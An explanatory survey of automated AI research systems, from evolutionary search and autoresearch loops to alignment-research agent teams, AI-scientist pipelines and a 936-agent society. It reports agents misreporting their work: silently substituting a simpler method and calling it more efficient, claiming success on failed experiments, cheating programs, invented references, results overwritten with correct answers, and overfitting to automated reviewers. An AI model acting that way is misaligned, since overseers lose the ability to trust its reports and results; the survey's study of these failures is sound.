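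They also built an allocator, BaSE, that keeps ten searches going and gives more calls to those that are doing well. On the Heilbronn problem with Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.874, compared with 0.678 for always revising the best program and 0.738 for ShinkaEvolve. BaSE waits for one search's result before deciding which to continue, so it needs fewer calls but does little to reduce elapsed time.

A company with idle chips can make many full-length runs at once and wait no longer than it would for one. In Chan and colleagues' tests, this doubled o1-preview's medals within the same 24 hours. In Oved and colleagues' tests, it raised OpenEvolve's circle-packing score from 2.547 for an average run to 2.623 for the best of 40, at 40 times the cost. An average EvoX run reached 2.614 in the same number of iterations as one OpenEvolve run, so a better search method gained nearly as much as 39 extra runs.

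A better model can also shorten sequential work, at least when people direct it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The pilot covered a single task and counted only the hours people actively worked, so the saving in elapsed time could be larger or smaller.

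## Automated experiment loops in machine learning research

Automated experiment loops test ideas by training models, which is slower and noisier than scoring a circle packing. They use small models to save compute, so a discovery matters much more if it also works on larger ones.

### Autoresearch: one file and five minutes

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a simple loop in which an AI agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model and its training procedure. A second file prepares the data and measures the result, and a third gives the agent instructions in plain English.

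Each edit gets a five-minute training run, and the agent restores the old file unless the error falls.

Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes worth keeping. Together, the changes cut the training time of a larger (but still small) model by 11%, or about 0.6% per change. The most useful part of the result is that the changes worked on a second model, because a change can do well in a five-minute test just by suiting very short training runs.

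The size of such a gain depends heavily on the starting code. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% improvement on a company model after 37 experiments run overnight.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for better model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. The loop is old, but the proposals are now better. Autoresearch uses a single agent, and Karpathy said the next step was to have many agents collaborate.

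### Sixteen processors instead of one

The makers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on cloud machines, gave one Claude Code agent the same task and 16 graphics processors. In 8 hours, and for under $300, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, about 700 of which gave valid results. They report that it reached its best score 9 times faster than a simulated agent with one processor, which would have needed about 72 hours.

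A ninefold speed-up from 16 processors is an efficiency of 56%. If Amdahl's law explained the whole shortfall, the share $s$ of the work that must run in sequence would follow from

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/16} = 9$$

which gives $s \approx 5\%$. Even unlimited processors could then make the search only about 19 times faster.

This reading is rough because nobody ran the search on one processor. One processor completes about 10 experiments an hour and the 16 completed about 90, the same ratio of 9. The simulation therefore seems to assume that an agent with one processor would run the same experiments in the same order. If so, the 5% mostly reflects processors sitting idle while the agent planned and launched its next experiments, and doesn't measure how many discoveries depended on earlier ones.

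With 16 processors, the agent tested 10 to 13 variants at a time, such as every combination of three values of one setting and four of another. An agent with one processor would have seen each result before choosing the next test, so it could have skipped some variants and finished in less than 72 hours. It could also have missed a good idea. The parallel agent tried six model widths at once and saw immediately that wider models did better. SkyPilot's developers think a sequential agent might have tried one width, seen no gain and moved on.

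The gains shrank quickly:

| Experiments | What the agent mainly varied | Error at the end | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | training settings | 0.981 | 0.022 |
| 200–420 | width of the model | 0.977 | 0.004 |
| 420–560 | settings for the wider model | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| 560–700 | the optimiser | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| 700–910 | combinations of settings | 0.974 | under 0.0001 |

The first 200 experiments took a little over two hours and produced three quarters of the total gain. Some of the later gain may come from faster hardware rather than better code. Three of the 16 processors were a faster type that fits about 9% more training into five minutes. Identical code scored about 0.005 better on them, which is more than the whole improvement after experiment 420. The agent detected the difference by itself and began to screen ideas on the slower processors and confirm the best on the faster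 ones.

The five-minute limit also affected the results. Smaller batches of data helped because they allowed more training steps within the limit, while deeper models failed because they got too few. A longer test might have reversed both findings.

### Eighty ideas at a time

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested many more ideas per round. A language model proposed a batch of ideas in ordinary language and turned each into code, and a cluster tested them in parallel. In later rounds, some new ideas had to combine the strengths of earlier successes, and the rest had to differ from earlier ideas.

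One task was to speed up the training of a language model with 124 million parameters, testing 80 ideas per round. The other was to improve a method for training a model to solve mathematics problems, testing 50 ideas per round. Each search lasted ten rounds. Each test on the first task took 25 minutes, so running all 800 one after another would take about two weeks. Running all 80 tests in each round at the same time would reduce the training time to just over four hours, but would occupy 640 processors, eight for each idea.

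On the first task, training time to a fixed error fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, and on the second, accuracy in mathematics rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. Only one of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, clearly kept improving over the rounds, and it found its best idea for the first task in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet had its best result on the mathematics task by the third of ten rounds.

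Si and colleagues also compared their search with best-of-n, using GPT-5 and up to 240 ideas. The search was clearly ahead from the second round. On many mathematical problems, by contrast, independent sampling had done about as well as evolution. Feedback may matter more here because language models are poor at predicting which training ideas will work, so each result gives them new information. The comparison covers only one model, one task and three rounds.

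Training a Qwen model to propose ideas by rewarding it for successful experiments improved its average idea but not its best one. By the end of training, 119 of every 128 proposals were one of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies evolution to a coding agent. The agent edits its own scaffold, including its tools and instructions, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of versions and can branch from older ones as well as the current best. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on a set of tasks from SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The system did worse without the archive or when a fixed agent made the edits.

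In principle such gains can compound, because a better coding agent may also be better at editing itself. But the language model never changed, so the system could only improve how well the scaffold used it. A run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new version, and the agent could not build on a version until it was finished.

### Nine agents on one alignment problem

Anthropic has tested teams of agents on research into AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team that worked on how a strong model can learn from a weaker one whose answers are often wrong. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

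$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct answers. A strong model that does no better than its teacher scores 0.

The researchers started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, and gave them a shared forum and shared code storage. In five days and 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000, the copies reached 0.97 on a dataset of chat responses. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days of tuning four published methods.

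Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of such agents could in principle compress months of research into hours. Their experiment doesn't test this, because every team had nine agents. Each training run also took up to two hours, so a project lasting a few hours would have time for only a few rounds of experiments, however many agents it used.

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. A second team, without these directions, soon concentrated on a few similar approaches. It progressed more slowly and, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), finished at almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69. Because there was only one team of each kind, luck may explain part of the difference.

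The agents' best method also worked on two kinds of data they had not used in the search, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal from the production model was too weak, but they also conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

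### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up in August 2026 made transfer to other tests and models a central aim. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in a small model, such as deception or flattery. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. For each of several benchmarks $b$, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

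$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking). All ten also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential for the gains to generalize. When a team worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but closed 2% on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another.

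The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, possibly as a side effect of the improvements. In five of them, the drop was 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The researchers' check for lost abilities missed these declines because it reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

This study also casts doubt on the value of distinct starting directions. On one of the ten failures, the researchers compared teams with five different human ideas, teams with one shared human idea and teams with none. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the noise. Five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods as the agents converged on one approach. This is better evidence than the April comparison because it used seven teams of each kind. However, the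 August agents used a newer model and a shared literature review, so different directions may still help weaker agents.

The researchers also tried to measure how much sharing results helped. On flattery, a team with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap, and a team without it closed 17.1%. But a team without internet access closed 29.4%, which suggests that six-point differences between single runs mean little.

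In two longer searches, progress slowed or stopped before the end. Teams of 12 agents, with eight processors per agent, spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in much larger open models. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the score reached 20.2 after a day and 38.7 by the third day, but 112 more submissions over the next 80 hours did not improve it. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the score reached 17.1 after a day but only 21.6 by the end of the week.

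In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap. The figure for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, was 72%. Sonnet 5's result looks much better than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4, perhaps because it tested its ideas on the model it was meant to improve. But the score covers only ten behaviours, whereas the full training has many other aims.

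### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible. In June 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested AI agents on 19 of the contest's past records. The agents struggled to reproduce known improvements, even with detailed hints.

A newer version of the contest counts training steps instead of time. Entrants may change only the optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training) and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how Codex and Claude Code worked on this version for two weeks in the spring of 2026. They used about 14,000 processor-hours on about 10,000 training runs. Claude got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

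However, the agents depended heavily on people's ideas. They could read other entrants' code, and after people beat their record, they regained the lead by building on the new entries. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The company's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Claude repeatedly reported that it had run out of options and stopped, which left about 22 idle hours in its first run.

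In his July talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), who ran the project, said he had expected some surprising ideas. The agents had combined published methods cleverly but had not found a new optimiser.

Bakouch then made 153 runs with 18 models, without internet access. Each run had eight processors, and he continued the most promising runs for days. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports the results. The starting baseline was 3,290 steps, and the latest human entry needed 2,600.

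| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 (better of two scaffolds) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |

By a rough estimate from these figures, running a model for longer helped far more on this task than running more copies would. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 48 steps if the results are normally distributed. The best of three runs would then beat the average by about 40 steps, and the best of 100 by about 120. Continuing Fable 5's best run for another week or so gained 284 steps.

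Most models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The better ones experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed changes after the surrounding code had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. A loop that undoes every unsuccessful edit, as autoresearch does, would usually miss such pairs.

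### How fair the human comparisons are

People and AI systems worked under very different conditions in these studies:

| Comparison | People | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a weak teacher | 2 researchers tuned four known methods for 7 days | 9 agents worked for 800 hours, with unlimited scoring on the test data |
| Ten alignment failures | 28 researchers had up to 8 hours per idea and ran no experiments | 5 agents per failure had up to 48 hours and usually scored 150 or more methods |
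| Training a model for mathematics | students competed in a university course | one search tested 500 ideas |
| Training a small language model quickly | a public community had worked on it since May 2024 | one search tested 800 ideas in ten rounds |

The study of ten failures makes the least equal comparison between agents and humans. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the agents' figure is an average over several runs of the best of many tested methods, while the humans' figure is the average of six people's untested proposals. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

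People proposed ideas for seven failures. For three of those, none of the ideas both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. The people who proposed these ideas might have been able to fix the problem after a single test run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison.

The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. If they worked at a steady rate of 150 methods in 48 hours, they had tested about 20 by then. The result therefore shows that a team of agents with a working evaluator soon overtakes people who don't have one, but not that the agents' first ideas were better.

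In the weak-teacher study, two people working eight-hour days would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Unlimited scoring let the agents select lucky results and exploit the evaluator in other ways, so the score of 0.97 is probably too high. The scores on mathematics and coding data are better evidence that the agents had found a real improvement. The study can't show what two people would have achieved with 800 hours and the same computing power.

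The mathematics comparison is closer. The students had the same limit on training time per run and reached 68.8%, compared with 69.4% for the search. Nobody recorded how many ideas the students tried.

People had more time to work on the speedrun than Si and colleagues' search did. The human record was under 2.1 minutes when the search reached 19.7 minutes, but METR (2026) counts 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, an effort that ten rounds of search could hardly match. In another test, described by Prime Intellect, agents had 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

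Comparing costs avoids some of these problems. METR (2026) estimated how the speedrun record improves with spending on people and on agents, including labour, model calls and computing. For people, each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in labour. In preliminary tests that spent more than $10,000 on agents, the agents were better value than people only up to a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

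## Systems that carry out whole studies and write papers

In an experiment loop such as autoresearch, a person chooses the question and supplies the test. AI-scientist pipelines do more of the work, including writing the paper. The hard part is telling which of their papers are correct and which contain anything new.

### How The AI Scientist works

Sakana AI released the first version of The AI Scientist in August 2024 and the second in April 2025. Lu, Lu and colleagues describe both versions in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026.

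The user first names a subfield of machine learning, and the system builds up a list of research ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experiment plan. It then searches a database of published papers and drops any idea that is too close to existing work.

The two versions differ mainly in how they run experiments. Version 1 needs a template, which is working code for a known training run, and it carries out the planned experiments one after another. Version 2 writes its own starting code and goes through four stages:

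```
get a first version of the experiment to work
tune its settings
run the planned experiments
remove parts to see which ones matter
```

Within each stage, version 2 builds a tree of programs by running several variants in parallel and developing the promising ones further. The best program from one stage becomes the starting point for the next. Extra machines can run more variants at once within a stage, but the four stages must still run in order.

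The system takes notes after each experiment and uses them to fill in a blank conference template, section by section. It searches for papers to cite in 20 rounds. Finally, the Automated Reviewer, a language model that follows the NeurIPS conference guidelines, writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

### Three papers at a workshop

With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by version 2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The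 other two papers fell below the threshold. The researchers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. Three submissions that each had a 70% chance would produce at most one acceptance about 22% of the time, so this result can't show whether the system was worse than the average entrant. People did not edit the papers, but they picked the most promising outputs at every stage, so the evaluator was partly human and the result doesn't measure the system's own success rate.

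Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to grade more papers than people could read. They compared its decisions on 2025 ICLR papers, which the underlying model could not have seen in training, with the conference's own decisions. The figures for human reviewers come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two groups of reviewers judged the same papers.

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer |
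|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (50% is chance) | 66% | 66% |
| Accepts a paper that should be rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Rejects a paper that should be accepted | 52% | 17% |

Sakana AI concludes that the Automated Reviewer is as reliable as human reviewers. Both have the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages of good and bad papers judged correctly. But the Automated Reviewer accepts more bad papers and rejects fewer good ones than human reviewers do, which matters a great deal when it has to filter many papers that are mostly weak. If one draft in ten deserves acceptance, 15% of the drafts the Automated Reviewer accepts are good, compared with 24% for human reviewers.

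This reviewer gave steadily higher scores to papers produced with newer language models, and the model's release date explained about half of the variation in scores. Scores were also higher when the system used more computing on each paper. With the latest models tested, the average paper came close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. Some of this improvement may be in the writing, since newer models write better and the reviewer judges a paper by reading it.

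An independent test of version 1 was much less favourable. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, used it with GPT-4o to look for ways to save energy in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Five of the 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. One that ran was meant to save energy but used more computing. The system searched the literature by simple keywords and labelled several established ideas as new, including micro-batching, a standard way of training on small groups of examples. The papers it wrote cited a median of five sources, and some contained invented results.

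Beel and colleagues still found the speed remarkable, since a paper took only 3.5 hours of human work and cost $6 to $15. The test used GPT-4o, which is long out of date, and many of these faults have become rarer. The result is therefore more useful now as a reminder of how cheaply a system can produce papers that look finished.

### ScientistTwo and 107 published papers

Google's ScientistTwo spends far more on each paper, mostly on experiments. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (*ScientistTwo*, 2026) gave it 107 problems from papers recently accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. For each problem, the system had to improve on the published method and write a paper about the improvement.

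ScientistTwo first lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes ideas to fix them, and ranks the ideas by novelty. It tests the top ones on a small part of the benchmark and runs the survivors on all of it. Each later round includes new versions of earlier ideas, informed by both successes and failures, and a few untried ideas from the original list. After choosing the best idea, the system removes components to see which ones help, then writes a draft. ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer, criticises the draft, and other agents run extra experiments to answer the criticism.

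ScientistTwo beat the published result on 86 of the 107 problems. The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. The system chooses its best idea by results on the full benchmark and reports its gains on the same benchmark, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates them somewhat.

Nam and colleagues graded the papers with two automated reviewers. ScholarPeer had helped to improve the drafts, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer had no part in the process. The table shows what happened on 49 papers as ScientistTwo went through more rounds of review:

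| Rounds of review | ScholarPeer rating | ScholarPeer accepts | Stanford rating | Stanford accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 46.9% | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9 | 79.6% | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 | 69.4% |

The first round made the papers more acceptable to both reviewers. The second raised ScholarPeer's scores again but barely changed the Stanford reviewer's, where the four-point drop amounts to two papers. By then the system was apparently learning to satisfy ScholarPeer. The reviewers also disagree on how the system's papers compare with the human papers behind ScientistTwo's ICML problems. ScholarPeer scores the system's papers higher, at 7.6 to 6.9, while the Stanford reviewer scores the human papers higher, at 6.1 to 5.7.

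Nine experienced researchers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with the human originals and rated them equal overall. They slightly preferred the human papers for their methods and ScientistTwo's for the breadth of their experiments. This comparison is the best evidence that ScientistTwo's papers are good, but it covers only problems on which the system had succeeded.

Nam and colleagues also audited the papers for integrity. Before any repairs, the audit reproduced the reported scores of all 50 papers it covered, but one program had cheated on its task, 19 of 1,840 references were invented, and 11 papers described a method that didn't match the code. After dedicated agents discarded the cheating program and corrected the other faults, all 49 remaining papers passed every check. Those agents check for the same faults as the audit does, so a perfect result isn't surprising. The audit doesn't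 assess whether an idea is new or a comparison is fair.

A ScientistTwo paper took two to three days and cost $3,765 on average, at least 250 times as much as one by the first AI Scientist. Most of the time and money went into refining and testing ideas. Gains were largest in the first rounds of refinement and then shrank, much as they did in the simpler experiment loops. Other systems also test many ideas for each success. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that needed about ten ideas to find one that beat the published method it started from. The paper also cites a larger project, DeepScientist, in which only 21 of about 5,000 ideas led to a real advance.

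### Parallel workers under a controller

In October 2026 Sakana AI published a successor to The AI Scientist. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main weaknesses of autonomous research agents are that their ideas stay within a narrow range and that they pursue small immediate gains in the score. Such an agent can end up doing little more than tuning settings.

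The system's controller runs several workers in parallel. In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a checklist for judging whether the program implements the idea. A second agent then writes and tests the program. The system records separately whether the program met the checklist and whether it raised the score, so an idea can count as properly tested even if it failed. Workers share their conclusions at the end of each cycle. Other agents then run controls on the winning program and write a paper, in which they must cite a result for each claim.

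Lange and colleagues tested one, two and four workers on the mathematics-training task that Si and colleagues had used, running each setup three times. Two workers matched the best score of a single worker in less than half the time. Four workers brought no further improvement. The researchers suspect that workers in larger groups tend to try similar small changes. Another possible reason is that the system divides a fixed budget of cycles among its workers, so with 50 cycles, each of four workers gets only 12 or 13 in sequence.

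Two workers without shared knowledge progressed more slowly, but their final scores were not significantly different. Sharing therefore seems to save time rather than lead to better programs, though three runs per version are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

On this task the agents mostly combined published techniques, which is close to the weakness the researchers had set out to fix. Another project, on Doc-to-LoRA, produced something more like an explanation. Doc-to-LoRA turns a document into small changes to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. The method splits a long document into chunks and merges their changes, which can make the model confuse facts from different chunks. In the test, the model had to recall one of up to four numbers hidden in a long text.

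The agents redesigned parts of the network and added training goals, but accuracy never rose above 51.7%. When they made the merging depend on the question, accuracy rose to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%. The agents concluded in their paper that the method's problem was choosing the right chunk, not storing the facts. This finding is useful if it also holds for real documents, which the agents did not test.

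People can add a lot to such work. The researchers used a development version of the system to write a paper on an unusual way of training neural networks, and a conference on artificial life accepted it. Before submitting the paper, they added text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. They removed citations that did not support the claims and changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to a claim that the two were about equal.

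### What goes wrong between the plan and the paper

Accepted papers reveal little about failed attempts. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, report all four of their attempts to take an idea to a finished paper with little human help. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude models for coding. Three attempts failed while the agents were running or evaluating experiments.

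One of the failures was a plan to combine two published methods for training an agent in a simulated world. The training run reached its time limit after 1% of the steps. The coding agent treated the delay as an error, replaced the method with a simpler standard one, and described the change as more efficient. Trehan and Chopra call this *implementation drift* and list it among the main causes of all three failures. Drift is a serious problem for any system that learns from its own results, because the substitute method's bad score counts against the original idea, which was never tested.

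They also found that the agents defaulted to outdated software from their training data, forgot earlier decisions, and reported success when an experiment had plainly failed. The fourth attempt led to a paper on why a method for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, can fail. The paper was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

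Four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate, and the models have since improved. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for failures on a larger scale and with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. For each task, they told the agent what earlier work had found and what remained unexplained, but not how the paper had resolved it. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each tried every task once, which gave complete records of 800 studies.

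Experts read a sample of the records and sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns. Many of these can't be detected from the final report alone. An agent may claim a result that its code doesn't produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran. So Fei and colleagues built a judge that could open the files and run the code. On 50 records that experts had also labelled, it found 81% of the failures, while a language model that read only the transcript found 64%.

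According to Fei and colleagues, most of the patterns arise because the agents rarely check what they have written against what they found, or ask whether their approach was sound. The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations, so starting more agents or mixing models may repeat the same mistakes. The study leaves open whether a better scaffold could force the agents to check, but ScientistTwo's repairs suggest that it can for simple faults such as invented references.

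### Agents that choose their own question

In all these studies, people decided what the research was about, at least in outline. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an agent only a sentence or two about where to look and let it choose the question. After 13 development runs and a pilot, Fujimura fixed the instructions and made four more runs. The paper reports the pilot and all four later runs, not just the successes, although Fujimura decided to count the pilot only after seeing three of the later results. All five runs went from a question to a revised paper in up to 14 hours of working time, with experiments run on a laptop. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level.

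In a development run where the instructions limited the field to computer science, one agent took many of its ideas from its own working conditions. It had limited storage, and 7 of its 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. After Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and suggested social problems that could be studied with public data, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems. Other things also changed between runs, but a single sentence from a person apparently widened the choice more than another run of the same agent did.

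Two consecutive runs even allow a rough estimate of how many ideas the agent had to draw on. They used the same model and almost the same instructions on choosing a topic, and neither could see the other. Each produced 15 candidates, and Fujimura counted seven matching pairs. If every idea were equally likely, that much overlap would suggest a pool of about

$$\frac{15 \times 15}{7} \approx 32$$

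ideas. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked ones they catch again. Some ideas are surely more likely than others, so the true pool is larger, but most of the remainder would turn up only rarely. Running such an agent a hundred times would then produce mostly repeats.

### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest experiment so far, reported in a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories produced 936 studies, most of them experiments on small language models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents posted their studies to a shared server, reviewed one another's work, and exchanged about 9,500 messages.

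In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Only 22.6% of all studies reported that the main hypothesis was supported, which suggests that the agents were not simply hiding negative results. But in 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents wrongly treated this as proof that there was no effect.

The agents also founded a journal, whose 1,408 reviews cost less than four cents each. Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions mentioned the limitation. When the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions, it found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer.

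Running the code also showed which of the referees' objections mattered. An agent turned 276 of them into tests, and the headline conclusion failed for 77 of the 156 major objections and 24 of the 120 minor ones. These checks are easy to run in parallel because each agent can test a paper without waiting for the others.

The agents did less well on new ideas. In the first of Maier's two comparisons with human research, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale. The agent papers scored about two points higher on rigour and on how well their claims fit the evidence, but 0.39 points lower on novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) accordingly calls the agents' research more rigorous than human research. However, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory,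 which had a structured process for replicating results. The models also rated only the text, a method the same study found unreliable.

The second comparison covered continual learning, which is about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones:

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduces a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
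| Proposes a fix that beats the strongest earlier method | 11% | 76% |

This comparison is unfair to the agents, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agent studies include everything they wrote on the subject. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If a conference had accepted 32% of the agent studies (40), including all 25 that introduced something new, the share introducing something new would still be only 63%. The same calculation gives about 34% for fixes that beat earlier methods.

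More agents clearly yield more studies, about one per agent. The experiment can't show how the number of new ideas grows, because the laboratories that joined later had different operators, budgets and topics. Still, several of its findings point to strong duplication. Most agents on the continual-learning thread diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader. Many of the agents also ran on the same family of models and shared its blind spots.

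Using a better model may widen the range of ideas more than running additional copies. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that don't reason before answering produced a narrow cluster of ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. No model proposed on its own that an effect might not exist, which people do more freely.

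### What each yardstick misses

Researchers have judged these systems by peer review, by automated review and by whether they beat a published score, and these methods often give conflicting results. Nam and colleagues ran their two automated reviewers on four papers accepted at Agents4Science 2025, and both rejected all four. The comparison cannot show whether the conference's standard was low or the automated reviewers are wrong about such papers.

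Human peer review is the closest of these methods to how scientists judge each other's work, but it is slow, so the evidence covers only a handful of papers. Reviewers also rarely run the code, and Fei and colleagues found that a report can look sound even when the files behind it contradict it.

Automated review costs little enough to run on thousands of papers, but it misses the same problems when the reviewer reads only the text. It is also easy to overfit to, as ScientistTwo's second round of review showed. It may be worst at judging the value of an idea. In the survey that Evans reports, automated evaluators agreed only weakly with experts, who themselves preferred ideas that resembled their own.

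A published score is harder to dispute, but a system can beat one without a new idea. ScientistTwo's paper compares it with AutoSOTA, which edits existing code to raise a single number. On four problems from ICLR 2026, AutoSOTA achieved a median gain of 5.0% and ScientistTwo 2.2%, although AutoSOTA changed only a few lines of settings each time. Over all problems, ScientistTwo was ahead, with 7.7% against 2.7%. A good score also doesn't guarantee an accurate paper. *ScientistOne* (2026) found that programs from the second version of The AI Scientist matched or beat human experts on all five computer-systems tasks tested, but the accompanying papers often misreported the numbers.

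Lange and colleagues ran their system 70 times on five tasks. Papers with better results tended to get better automated reviews, but the correlation was 0.44, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in review rankings unexplained.

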